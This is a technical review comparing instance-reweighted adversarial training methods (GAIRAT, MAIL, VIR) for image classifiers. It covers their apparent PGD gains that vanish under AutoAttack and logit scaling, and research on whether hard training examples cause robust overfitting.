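The weighted methods raised accuracy under PGD, but tests with other attacks soon showed that the gains were specific to PGD and closely related attacks. GAIRAT raised a wide network's CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.73% to 53.76% and lowered its natural accuracy by about one percentage point. MAIL did at least as well. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, who proposed it, accuracy under PGD-100 rose from 48.91% to 55.25% on ResNet-18 and from 49.43% to 58.86% on WideResNet-32-10.

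### The logit-scaling attack on GAIRAT

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, modified PGD by multiplying the network's logits by a positive constant before the softmax. This changes the gradient that the attack follows but not the network's predictions. They tried constants from 0.01 to 100, and 10 lowered GAIRAT's accuracy the most. PGD+ in the table is a stronger version of PGD with 40 steps and five random starts.

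| Training | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

An attacker can choose the constant that scales the logits, so the fair comparison uses each network's lowest accuracy. On that basis, ordinary adversarial training keeps 46.1% and GAIRAT 43.3%, so GAIRAT trails by nearly three points after leading by seven under PGD-20. Ordinary adversarial training has higher figures with scaled logits because the scaling weakened the attack, not because the network became more robust.

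The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains why the same change helps one attack and hurts the other. With respect to the image, it is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each bracket is the direction that raises the logit of a rival class $k$ relative to the true class. The attack follows a mixture of these directions, weighted by the rivals' probabilities. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1, one close rival has 0.8 and the eight other classes have 0. The close rival gets 22% of the weight, and the rest goes to directions towards classes the attack is less likely to reach. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives the close rival more than 99% of the weight.

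Scaling has the opposite effect in a network with larger gaps between its logits, because it causes the usual form of gradient masking, in which the gradient vanishes. GAIRAT seems to have a different form, in which the logits are so close together that the gradient points in a poor direction.

Hitaj and colleagues also call the effect gradient masking, but they say that scaling strengthens a gradient that GAIRAT's training had weakened. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's size should matter only where it rounds to zero, and its direction is probably the larger problem. If so, an attack that directly targets the highest-scoring wrong class, as the Carlini-Wagner (CW) objective does, should succeed without scaling. It did when Fakorede and colleagues ran PGD steps on the CW objective against ResNet-18, where accuracy was 40.95% with GAIRAT and 51.75% with ordinary adversarial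 training.

Running PGD for more steps doesn't reveal the weakness. Hitaj and colleagues point out that even 200 very small steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

### Small logit margins

Masking explains why GAIRAT looked robust, but not why it was less robust than ordinary adversarial training. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the logits in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. (Their own method, SOVR, switches to a different loss for vulnerable images.) They trained PreActResNet-18 networks with the main weighted methods and measured how far the true class's logit exceeded the largest other logit on attacked training images. At the end of training, the average margin was 3.66 with ordinary adversarial training, 0.26 with GAIRAT and 0.03 with MAIL.

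Ordinary training produced two groups of images, one with margins near zero and one with large margins. With GAIRAT and MAIL, only the group near zero remained, because the weights reduced the margins of the easy images without increasing those of the vulnerable ones.

A small logit margin is not a weakness by itself, since dividing every logit by ten shrinks all the margins and changes no prediction. Kanai and colleagues therefore also compared the margin with how quickly the logits change near the image. They count an image as potentially misclassified if

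$$z_y(x) - \max_{k\neq y} z_k(x) \;<\; \varepsilon\,\big(\max_k \|\nabla_x z_k(x)\|_1 + \|\nabla_x z_y(x)\|_1\big)$$

Rescaling the logits changes both sides equally, so it cannot affect the result. Most of the weighted methods had more such images than ordinary training did. This is an estimate rather than a guarantee, because the gradients describe the network's behaviour only at the image itself. However, methods with a large share of such images on the test set also had low accuracy under AutoAttack.

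Their measurements support the masking explanation too. GAIRAT had the smallest loss gradients with respect to the image, and MAIL the second smallest. They also ran SPSA, an attack that uses only the network's outputs and estimates a gradient from many small random changes. SPSA uses less information than PGD, so accuracy under it should normally be higher. This was true of ordinary training, which had 52.5% accuracy under PGD-100 and 56.8% under SPSA. But GAIRAT had 62.0% under PGD-100 and only 47.4% under SPSA, and MAIL had 55.0% and 49.1%.

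In an appendix, Kanai and colleagues repeated the logit-scaling attack. The accuracy of GAIRAT and MAIL again tended to fall as the scaling constant grew. But on CIFAR-10 with the small network, their own method, SOVR, had the lowest accuracy under this attack, even though it beat all the weighted methods under AutoAttack. They conclude that logit scaling is not the worst-case attack. They attribute SOVR's low rank to the other methods' high robustness to PGD, from which the attack derives, rather than to a special weakness of SOVR.

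This contradicts Hitaj and colleagues less than it may seem to. If a network's accuracy falls when its logits are scaled, that is good evidence that plain PGD overestimated its robustness. Comparing networks under the scaled attack is much less informative, because the attack may still be far from the worst case for some of them. SOVR's accuracy under logit scaling was higher than its 49.4% under AutoAttack. If GAIRAT's was higher still, logit scaling overestimated GAIRAT's robust accuracy by at least 11 points, since its accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.7%.

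Gao and colleagues instead blame the neglect of images that withstand PGD but not other attacks. They found that GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the training images a weight below 0.2. But one of their experiments suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. When they trained GAIRAT with CW instead of PGD, it still did worse under CW than ordinary training. They take this to mean that the step-count weights suit only PGD. The result also fits the small-margin explanation, which doesn't depend on the training and test attacks being different.

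### GAIRAT and MAIL under AutoAttack

Four groups have published AutoAttack results for these methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 or its close variant:

| Experiments by | Ordinary adversarial training | GAIRAT | MAIL-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 44.90% | 33.35% | 44.22% |
| Gao and colleagues | 48.57% | 32.57% | not tested |
| Kanai and colleagues | 48.0% | 37.7% | 39.6% |
| Fakorede and colleagues | 47.92% | 32.89% | 44.22% |

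GAIRAT loses ten to sixteen points in every row, so its failure is well established. Apart from the row with an unusually weak baseline, the smallest loss comes from Kanai and colleagues, who also used milder weights. Their weight fell to one half at eight PGD steps, compared with four in the original setting, which Fakorede and colleagues used. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that steeper weights do more harm.

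There is less evidence on MAIL-AT. Fakorede and colleagues appear to have copied their figures for it from Wang and colleagues, since the two sets match almost exactly, including the standard deviations. The figures for the wide network come from WideResNet-32-10, while the other rows of that table use WideResNet-34-10. Wang and colleagues found a loss of only 0.7 points in their own comparison, but their baseline is three points below everyone else's. Against a typical baseline of 48%, MAIL-AT loses nearly four points. Kanai and colleagues found a loss of more than eight. They list the margin at which the weight is one half as 0.5, while the original has −0.5, which could be a difference in notation or a real change to the method.

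The losses also appear in larger networks and other datasets. On WideResNet-34-10, Kanai and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 51.9% for ordinary training, 41.8% for GAIRAT and 43.3% for MAIL. In tables from Kanai and colleagues and from Fakorede and colleagues, both weighted methods scored 2 to 9 points below ordinary training on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The weighted methods also did worse at larger perturbation budgets. At 12/255, the small network reached 28.6% with ordinary training, 19% with GAIRAT and 20.2% with MAIL.

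Later papers repeat many of these numbers, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its method with GAIRAT and MAIL on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but its figures for those two methods match earlier tables almost digit for digit, so they probably don't come from new runs.

One result is more favourable to GAIRAT. An older copy of the RobustBench table on Nicholas Carlini's website lists a GAIRAT network trained with extra data at 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, the paper that introduced the extra data, has the same architecture and scores 59.53%. The weights seem to have neither harmed nor improved robustness there, though the two training procedures may differ in other ways.

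### VIR under AutoAttack

VIR combines the network's confidence on the natural image with the KL divergence between its natural and attacked outputs, and it adds a floor. Fakorede and colleagues tested it against both GAIRAT and MAIL. Their main results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 are averages over four runs:

| Training | Natural accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Drop from PGD-100 to AutoAttack |
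|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.12% | 51.58% | 47.92% | 3.7 |
| GAIRAT | 83.33% | 54.91% | 32.89% | 22.0 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.32% | 55.25% | 44.22% | 11.0 |
| VIR-AT | 84.59% | 56.42% | 48.21% | 8.2 |
| TRADES | 83.56% | 52.07% | 48.32% | 3.8 |
| VIR-TRADES | 82.03% | 54.86% | 51.03% | 3.8 |

VIR-AT avoids the losses of GAIRAT and MAIL-AT. It has the highest accuracy in the table under PGD-100, nearly five points above ordinary training, but its lead over ordinary training shrinks to 0.29 points under AutoAttack, the stronger test. Across four runs of each method, the AutoAttack results had a standard deviation of 0.35 points for ordinary training and 0.08 for VIR-AT. If the two methods were equally robust, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

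The drop of 8.2 points is more than twice that of ordinary training, which suggests that VIR-AT still has a mild form of the PGD-specific robustness seen in GAIRAT. Results from Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs, also suggest this. Under Square Attack, ordinary training kept 55.32% accuracy, well above its PGD-100 accuracy, while VIR-AT kept 56.89%, only half a point above its PGD-100 accuracy. PGD is still a slightly stronger attack than Square Attack on VIR-AT, so VIR-AT does not clearly fail in the way GAIRAT does.

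Fakorede and colleagues ran the same comparison on other networks and datasets. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection. In the last row, the training data also included 20 million synthetic images from a generative model. All figures are accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Network and data | Ordinary adversarial training | VIR-AT | TRADES | VIR-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
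| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 51.90% | 51.94% | 53.09% | 54.55% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.75% | 24.73% | 24.83% | 26.25% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 45.94% | 45.91% | 45.64% | 50.06% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 18.06% | 18.42% | 16.81% | 18.68% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 and 20 million synthetic images | 62.42% | 62.95% | 63.03% | 64.31% |

In the first three rows, VIR-AT is within 0.04 points of ordinary training. It does best with the synthetic images, gaining 0.53 points under AutoAttack and 1.13 points of natural accuracy. The reported spread for the AutoAttack figures is only about 0.1 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the gain. But the weights also shrink the whole loss, which could account for some of the improvement.

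VIR-TRADES looks much better, gaining between 1.3 and 4.4 points over TRADES in the five rows, and 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. These gains are many times the spread between runs. A separate ensemble of attacks, Margin Decomposition, gives nearly the same result on ResNet-18 (50.89% for VIR-TRADES and 48.29% for TRADES), so the gains don't look like an artefact of AutoAttack. It is still unclear whether the unequal weights produced them.

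### What each part of VIR contributes

Fakorede and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 with parts of the VIR-AT weight removed and with different floors:

| Weight on the loss | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.58% | 47.92% |
| KL divergence alone | 51.17% | 47.95% |
| Confidence term alone | 54.50% | 45.48% |
| Product of the two, no floor | 57.20% | 47.32% |
| Product, floor of 0.007 | 56.42% | 48.21% |
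| Product, floor of 0.1 | 53.52% | 48.17% |

Weighting only by the natural-adversarial gap, measured here by KL divergence, barely changes accuracy (0.4 points under PGD-100 and 0.03 under AutoAttack). The confidence term gives VIR-AT most of its advantage under PGD, but used alone it lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.4 points. It therefore behaves like a milder version of GAIRAT and MAIL.

Multiplying the confidence term by the divergence recovers 1.8 of those 2.4 points. This is the best evidence in the paper that the divergence contributes something, perhaps by lowering the weight of misclassified images whose output the attack barely changes. But the divergence is usually well below 1, so the multiplication also makes every update smaller. Smaller updates after the burn-in period would keep the network closer to the unweighted network it started from, which would produce the same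 recovery. An experiment that rescaled the product to the same average as the confidence term could separate the two explanations.

In these experiments, stronger weighting raised accuracy under PGD but not under AutoAttack, the stronger test. Lowering the floor of the weight function from 0.1 to zero made the weights more unequal and raised accuracy under PGD-100 by 3.7 points, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.85 points. Across ten combinations of the function's other two constants, accuracy ranged from 54.38% to 56.68% under PGD-100 and only from 47.70% to 48.25% under AutoAttack. Unweighted training reached 47.92% under AutoAttack, in the middle of that range.

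### The strength of the penalty in VIR-TRADES

The floor in VIR-TRADES makes the penalty coefficient at least 8 for every image, twice the coefficient of the TRADES baseline on ResNet-18. That alone could explain why VIR-TRADES is more robust than the baseline on ResNet-18 and has 1.5 points less natural accuracy.

Fakorede and colleagues didn't run TRADES with a matching coefficient, but another of their experiments is close to that. In it, they lowered the constant $\alpha$ from 8 to 1, so the floor makes up almost all of the weight. The table gives the resulting coefficients for two typical images, one with a natural true-class probability of 0.9 and a divergence of 0.1, and a more vulnerable one with a probability of 0.2 and a divergence of 0.3.

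| Training | Coefficient, safer image | Coefficient, more vulnerable image | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 4 | 4 | 83.56% | 48.32% |
| VIR-TRADES, $\alpha = 1$ | 8.0 | 8.8 | 82.10% | 50.08% |
| VIR-TRADES, $\alpha = 8$ | 8.3 | 14.6 | 82.03% | 51.03% |
| VIR-TRADES, $\alpha = 8$, floor of 2.0 | 10.3 | 16.6 | 80.86% | 50.56% |

With nearly equal weights, VIR-TRADES keeps 1.76 points of its 2.71-point gain in robustness, or about two-thirds, and loses almost as much natural accuracy as it does with its usual weights. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a stronger penalty, which anyone can get by changing one number in TRADES.

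The remaining 0.95 points are harder to explain. Increasing $\alpha$ also raises the average coefficient, but the last row suggests that this alone doesn't account for the gain, since a higher floor lowers accuracy both on natural images and under AutoAttack. Unequal weights may therefore explain some or all of the gain. However, going from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 7$ adds only 0.44 points, while going from 7 to 8 adds 0.51. If Fakorede and colleagues chose the setting for its test results, some of that last increase is probably luck.

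Other comparisons fit the idea that strength matters most. On the wide network, where the baseline's coefficient of 6 is closer to that of VIR-TRADES, the gain is only 1.46 points. *SOAR* (2020) reports TRADES runs with different coefficients on a small network. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) prints the same figures and identifies the network as ResNet10. Accuracy under PGD-100 was 42.12% with a coefficient of 3, 44.11% with 5, 44.80% with 7 and 45.19% with 9, after which it fell slightly. On this curve, doubling the coefficient from 4 to 8 would add nearly two points. It would also lower natural accuracy by about three points, twice what VIR-TRADES lost, so the trade-off was worse in that small network. These runs didn't use AutoAttack, and a ten-layer network is only a rough guide to larger ones.

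MAIL-TRADES offers a partial check, because its weights always average 1. Wang and colleagues found 50.60% accuracy under AutoAttack on ResNet-18, against 48.10% for TRADES. The gain is nearly as large as VIR-TRADES's, without an increase in the average weight, but natural accuracy fell by 2.2 points. On WideResNet-32-10, the gain was only 0.5 points and natural accuracy fell by 2.4. Weights that average 1 can still strengthen the penalty overall, because they are largest on images with small margins, where the penalty may also be large. MAIL-TRADES also reverses the order of the two distributions in the divergence, so the weights may not account for the whole gain. The result is still the best reason to think that weights can help when they apply to the TRADES penalty and not to the cross-entropy loss. TRADES keeps the natural loss at full weight for every image, so it can't neglect the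 easy ones completely.

Small changes in tuning can have effects of a similar size. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) retrained TRADES on WideResNet-34-10 and changed only the weight decay, from 0.0002 to 0.0005. The original network scored 53.08% under AutoAttack, and the retrained ones scored 53.94% in one table and 54.28% in another. VIR-TRADES scored 54.55% on the same architecture, so its lead over a well-tuned TRADES could be only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

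A simple control would be to train TRADES with a constant coefficient of about 9 or 10, introduced at the same epoch as VIR's weights, and compare it with VIR at equal natural accuracy. No one seems to have run this control. VIR also seems to have no independent replication, since all of its results come from the group that proposed it.

### How large the effects are

Other changes to training have had larger effects than weighting, even if all of VIR-TRADES's gain came from its weights. In Fakorede and colleagues' experiments, ordinary adversarial training scored 51.90% under AutoAttack on WideResNet-34-10 and 62.42% on the smaller WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million synthetic images. The data thus added more than ten points, compared with half a point for VIR-AT's weights and 1.3 points for VIR-TRADES's. In Kanai and colleagues' experiments, adding adversarial weight perturbation, which also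 attacks the network's parameters during training, raised ordinary adversarial training on the wide network from 51.9% to 55.0%.

Reported gains on the small network are also larger for newer methods. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* adds a component that changes the network's internal activations, and reports a 4.99-point improvement over ordinary adversarial training against an ensemble of attacks on ResNet-18. Methods of this type need careful evaluation, because an adapted attack lowered the score of another defence that modifies activations, MeanSparse, by two points.

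The best results are far above anything that weighting has achieved. On CIFAR-10, the leading network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy, about nine points above VIR-TRADES with synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, the leader has 42.66%, against 26.25% for VIR-TRADES on ResNet-18. The leading networks are much larger and use 50 million or more synthetic images, so the comparison is not evidence against weighting itself. They are also more accurate on natural images. According to Bunzel, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65%, against 89.73% for VIR-TRADES with synthetic images.

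When differences in accuracy are this small, details of the evaluation can matter as much as the weights. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only three attacks and a quarter of the test images to save computation, and its accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. This difference is about as large as the largest gain reported for VIR-AT under AutoAttack.

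## Whether hard examples should count for more or for less

The schemes that lost robustness under AutoAttack gave the most weight to images that the network misclassifies under attack. Some of those images lie just across a decision boundary, and the network might classify them correctly after a little more training. Others stay misclassified for most of a training run. Several researchers now argue that training should give these hard examples less weight, which is the opposite of what GAIRAT and MAIL do.

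### Difficulty over a whole training run

GAIRAT, MAIL and VIR compute their weights from the current network, so they can't distinguish an image that is always hard from one that the network happens to get wrong in this epoch. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, average each image's loss over all $M$ epochs of a run:

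$$\bar{L}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} L(f_{\theta_t}(x'_t), y)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the network's parameters in epoch $t$, and $x'_t$ is the image as attacked in that epoch. An image's difficulty is its rank by average loss, measured as the share of training images with a lower average loss. It runs from about 0 for the easiest image to about 1 for the hardest.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, mostly use the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the network misclassifies the image and 0 when it doesn't. An image that the network gets wrong in 60 of 90 epochs has an average of 0.67. They also tried the error-vector norm,

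$$\|p(x) - e_y\|_2$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. This norm is 0 for a perfect prediction and about 1.41 for a completely confident mistake. Its average approximates the size of the update that the image causes in training.

The choice among these scores matters little, since Liu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.95 between average loss and average 0-1 error. The ranks also hardly depend on training length or the network. Doubling the number of epochs moved an image's rank by 0.02 on average, and switching from ResNet-18 to a wide network moved it by 0.03 to 0.04. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33 (Liu and colleagues give 0.375, but a third is the right figure for evenly spread ranks). Run-averaged difficulty is therefore mostly a property of the image. Nobody has shown this for the single-epoch measures.

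How hard an image ranks also depends on the attack. An image's rank differed by 0.17 on average between its unattacked and PGD-attacked versions, about half the difference expected from unrelated rankings. Lee and colleagues score unattacked images for their training method, while Liu and colleagues score attacked ones, so the two groups may disagree about a fair number of the hardest images.

Some images that are hard for models are also hard for people. Liu and colleagues report that the easiest airplanes in CIFAR-10 look much alike, while the hardest are varied and atypical. A few of the hardest are ambiguous or mislabeled.

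### Training without the hardest images

The simplest test is to remove images and measure how robust accuracy changes. Lee and colleagues did this with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), an efficient alternative to AutoAttack.

| Training images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (A³) |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
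| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training data made the network 1.6 points more robust, even though losing that much data would normally make a robust network worse. It also lowered natural accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing the easiest fifth left natural accuracy unchanged but lowered robustness by two points. If a network's capacity is as scarce as the case for GAIRAT assumes, these results suggest that the hardest images are a poor use of it.

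The table also suggests that different images matter for the two kinds of accuracy. Ge and colleagues (2023) explicitly separate the inputs that matter mainly for accuracy from those that matter mainly for robustness.

Robust accuracy started to fall once Lee and colleagues removed more than the hardest 20% of images. The benefit also depends on the perturbation budget. Removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at 8/255 and 0.7 points at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.3 points at 2/255. Part of the benefit may come from which classes the removed images belong to, because the hardest images come disproportionately from a few classes. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% overall raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, while removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it only to 54.22%. Differences this small could be noise, though the same pattern appeared with three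 other difficulty scores.

A more drastic test trains on one end of the ranking alone:

| 10,000 training images | Ordinary training, natural accuracy | Adversarial training, natural accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy (A³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| Hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The hardest images are almost as useful as the easiest for ordinary training but nearly useless for adversarial training, where they produce robust accuracy below the 10% expected from random guessing. This failure depends on the perturbation budget, since at 2/255 the hardest images still gave 22.54% robust accuracy, compared with 62.00% for the easiest.

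Liu and colleagues ran almost the same experiment on ResNet-18 with equal numbers of examples from every class. Their network also did hardly better than guessing on attacked test images, so class imbalance can't be the explanation. Training for three times as long didn't help, and neither did other learning rates or a different optimiser.

Another of their experiments seems to contradict the benefit of pruning. They trained on the 10,000 easiest images, then the 20,000 easiest, and so on up to the full set. As long as they stopped each run at its best point, adding even the hardest images still helped.

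Timing is the most likely explanation. Liu and colleagues left out the hard images from the start. In their main pruning experiments, Lee and colleagues trained on all the images for the first 90 of 110 epochs, then removed the hard ones shortly before the learning rate dropped. Hard images may help while the network is still learning general features and hurt once it can fit them individually. But the studies also used different networks and class balances, and no one has varied the timing alone.

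### Whether the network memorises hard images

Lee and colleagues think that adversarial training can fit hard images only by memorising them. They trained one network with the 5,000 hardest images and another without them, then attacked both on those images. The first reached up to 100% accuracy and the second 0%. When they repeated this with the 5,000 easiest images, the network trained without them still classified many correctly under attack.

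Much of this contrast comes from how the images were chosen. The network gets the hardest images wrong for most of a run even while it trains on them, so it is unlikely to get them right without training on them. Since robust networks also fail on nearly half of the test images under attack, one should expect roughly complete failure on the hardest tenth of any unseen set.

A test with random labels is more convincing. Lee and colleagues replaced the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones, and compared the result with leaving the images out:

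| The 5,000 hardest images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (A³) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Left out | 85.99% | 48.81% |

These accuracies are lower than the earlier ones because they were measured at the end of 200 epochs, after robust overfitting. The random labels lowered natural accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. For robustness, training on these images with their correct labels was therefore almost no better than training on them with random labels.

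To explain the pattern, Lee and colleagues extend the model of robust and non-robust features. Their version has two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and every feature that isn't fixed at zero has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can shift each feature by $\varepsilon$.

- A normal image has a robust feature that averages $\eta y$ and many weak features that average $\beta\eta y$, with $\beta\eta < \varepsilon < \eta$. The attack can therefore reverse the weak features but not the robust one. Its memorisation feature is zero.
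- A hard image has the same weak features, but its robust feature is zero. Its memorisation feature averages $\eta y$ on training images and only $\beta\eta y$ on new ones.

The memorisation feature thus looks robust during training, but an attack can reverse it on any image the network hasn't seen. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard training images, the other two weights are

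$$w_{\text{robust}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}, \qquad w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

so every additional hard image moves weight from the robust feature to the memorisation feature. Lee and colleagues prove that robust accuracy then falls on new images of both kinds. Natural accuracy falls on normal images and rises on hard ones, and the total rises as long as $n^3 \le \beta m^3$. All of this agrees with the pruning results.

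However, the proof assumes without justification that the constant $b$ in an image's score isn't zero, although the two classes are symmetric and the training objective behind the weights contains no such constant. The assumption matters because a new normal image has no memorisation feature, so its score is the robust feature times $w_{\text{robust}}$, plus $b$. If $b$ is zero, shrinking $w_{\text{robust}}$ changes the size of the score but never its sign, and hard images do no harm.

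The effect can also be small when $b$ isn't zero. With $\eta = 2$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $b = 1$, robust accuracy on normal images is 73.9% without any hard training images and 73.3% when a fifth of them are hard. With $b = 0$ it is 84.1% in both cases. The model describes what memorisation would look like, but it assumes that hard images have no robust features, so the argument depends on the experiments.

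### Why training on hard images could hurt

Liu and colleagues take a different route and ask how well a classifier does after training on images of a single difficulty. In their linear model, each group of images has two class centres at a distance $r$ on either side of the origin, so a larger $r$ makes a group easier. The attacker may move an image by a total (Euclidean) distance of $\varepsilon$. After training on group $l$ alone, the error under attack on a mixture of all groups is

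$$R = \sum_k q_k \; P\big(Z > r_k\, g(r_l) - \varepsilon\big)$$

where $q_k$ is the share of group $k$ in the test data and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The function $g$ measures how closely the learned direction matches the true one, and it grows with $r_l$. Training on an easier group therefore gives a lower error on every group.

The difference also grows with the attack budget $\varepsilon$. Suppose that all test images have $r = 3$, and that $g$ is 0.9 after training on easy images and 0.7 after training on hard ones. Without an attack, the error rates are 0.3% and 1.8%. With $\varepsilon = 1$ they are 4.5% and 13.6%, so the gap grows from 1.4 points to 9.

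This explains why poor training data lowers robust accuracy more than natural accuracy, but not why adversarial training fails on hard images. Another theorem of Liu and colleagues shows that, in this model, adversarial training learns the same direction as ordinary training, so $g$ doesn't depend on the budget $\varepsilon$, which matters only at test time. The two kinds of training should then give the same natural accuracy on the hardest images, yet Lee and colleagues measured 77.6% with ordinary training and 19.9% with adversarial training. The theorem also compares one group with another, and doesn't cover what happens when hard images are added to a set of easy ones.

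Liu and colleagues' result for nonlinear models is closer to the practical problem. For a network that fits its training images well under attack, they prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the network's output can change as the input changes. A network with a large constant can react strongly to a small perturbation. The bound increases with the attack budget, the closeness of the fit, and the difficulty of the images.

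Difficulty here means uncertainty about the label. If two nearly identical images have different labels, a network that fits both has to change its output over a very short distance. Fitting them under attack is harder because the output also has to stay stable in a neighbourhood around each image. A mislabelled image surrounded by images from another class creates the same problem.

Nobody can compute the true constant for a deep network, so Liu and colleagues estimated upper bounds for ResNet-18. These were about 145,000 after adversarial training on the 10,000 easiest images, 936,000 on random ones and 5.7 million on the hardest. When the network was trained on the full set, the estimate rose from near the easy-image value to near the hard-image value. Such upper bounds can be far above the true values, and the theorem is about a lower bound, so only their order means much. That order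 matches the prediction, and the late rise coincides with robust overfitting.

### Hard images and small losses

Both groups conclude that fitting hard images causes robust overfitting. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, that images with a small loss cause it.

Researchers sorted training images by their current loss under attack and removed those in certain ranges. When they removed images with large losses at about epoch 100, when the learning rate first drops, robust accuracy still fell afterwards. When they instead removed images with small losses, beginning at the start of training, robust accuracy did not fall after the learning rate dropped.

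Most of the contradiction arises because the two groups measure loss over different periods. Suppose one image has a loss of 2.3 for the first 100 epochs and 0.1 for the next 100, while another has a loss of 0.1 throughout. Yu and colleagues would count both as small-loss images in epoch 150. Liu and colleagues would call the first one hard, because its loss averaged over the run is 1.2, compared with 0.1 for the second.

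In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues separated the images that the network learned early, whose losses were already small before epoch 100, from those it learned later. They found that the second group was mainly responsible for the overfitting. Liu and colleagues likewise found that, late in training, the loss fell fastest in the harder groups while test error rose. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, accuracy on the attacked hard training images began to rise at epoch 100, while accuracy on the easy ones did not change.

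Removing the images with large losses at epoch 100 did not stop the overfitting, and the reason is still unclear. Those images should include most of the hard ones, so removing them should have prevented the network from memorising them. Perhaps the hardest images are only part of the cause, and the network also overfits to the images of middling difficulty that stayed in the training set.

The figures from Lee and colleagues support the same conclusion. Unpruned training peaked at 51.80% in their shorter runs and ended at 46.07% after 200 epochs. Without the 5,000 hardest images it ended at 48.81%, so removing them recovered about half of the decline. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the late-learned images in their experiment were also among the hardest by average loss, which would be useful to know.

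The level of the loss may also matter more than the choice of images. Removing every image whose loss falls below a threshold keeps any image's loss from falling much further. Hard images would then matter because getting their loss well below the threshold takes the most distortion.

Yu and colleagues' own remedy follows this idea. Minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT) leaves images with a loss above a threshold alone and raises the loss of the others. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.5. They tried two versions, and the table gives their results for PreActResNet-18:

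| Training | PGD-20, best epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.29% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| MLCAT, scaled loss | 56.90% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| MLCAT, perturbed parameters | 58.48% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

The first version scales each small loss up to 1.5, so an image with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 15. The extra weight therefore goes to images that the network has already learned. GAIRAT does the reverse, yet with both methods robust accuracy rises under PGD and drops sharply under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the sensitivity to scaled logits that Hitaj and colleagues found in GAIRAT. Very uneven weights on the adversarial loss seem dangerous whichever images they favour.

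The second version shifts the network's parameters instead of reweighting images. Before each update, it moves them in the direction that raises the loss on the small-loss images, then computes the update from the shifted parameters. This almost eliminated the overfitting and added 2.7 points at the best epoch. Most of that gain comes from the perturbation itself. Adversarial weight perturbation, which does the same for all images, reached 49.94% in the paper's tests, so choosing the small-loss images added less than a point.

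### Less weight or a softer label

Lee and colleagues built their remedy on label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 for the true class with a smaller number and divides the remainder among the other classes. Their difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS) smooths the labels of hard images most. If $s_i$ is an image's difficulty, rescaled so that the easiest image has 0 and the hardest 1, the target for its true class is

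$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

With the method's usual setting of $\lambda = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps a target of 1 for its correct class, while the hardest gets 0.5, with about 0.06 for each of the nine other classes. The method collects difficulty scores for 90 epochs and then starts smoothing the labels, ten epochs before the learning rate drops.

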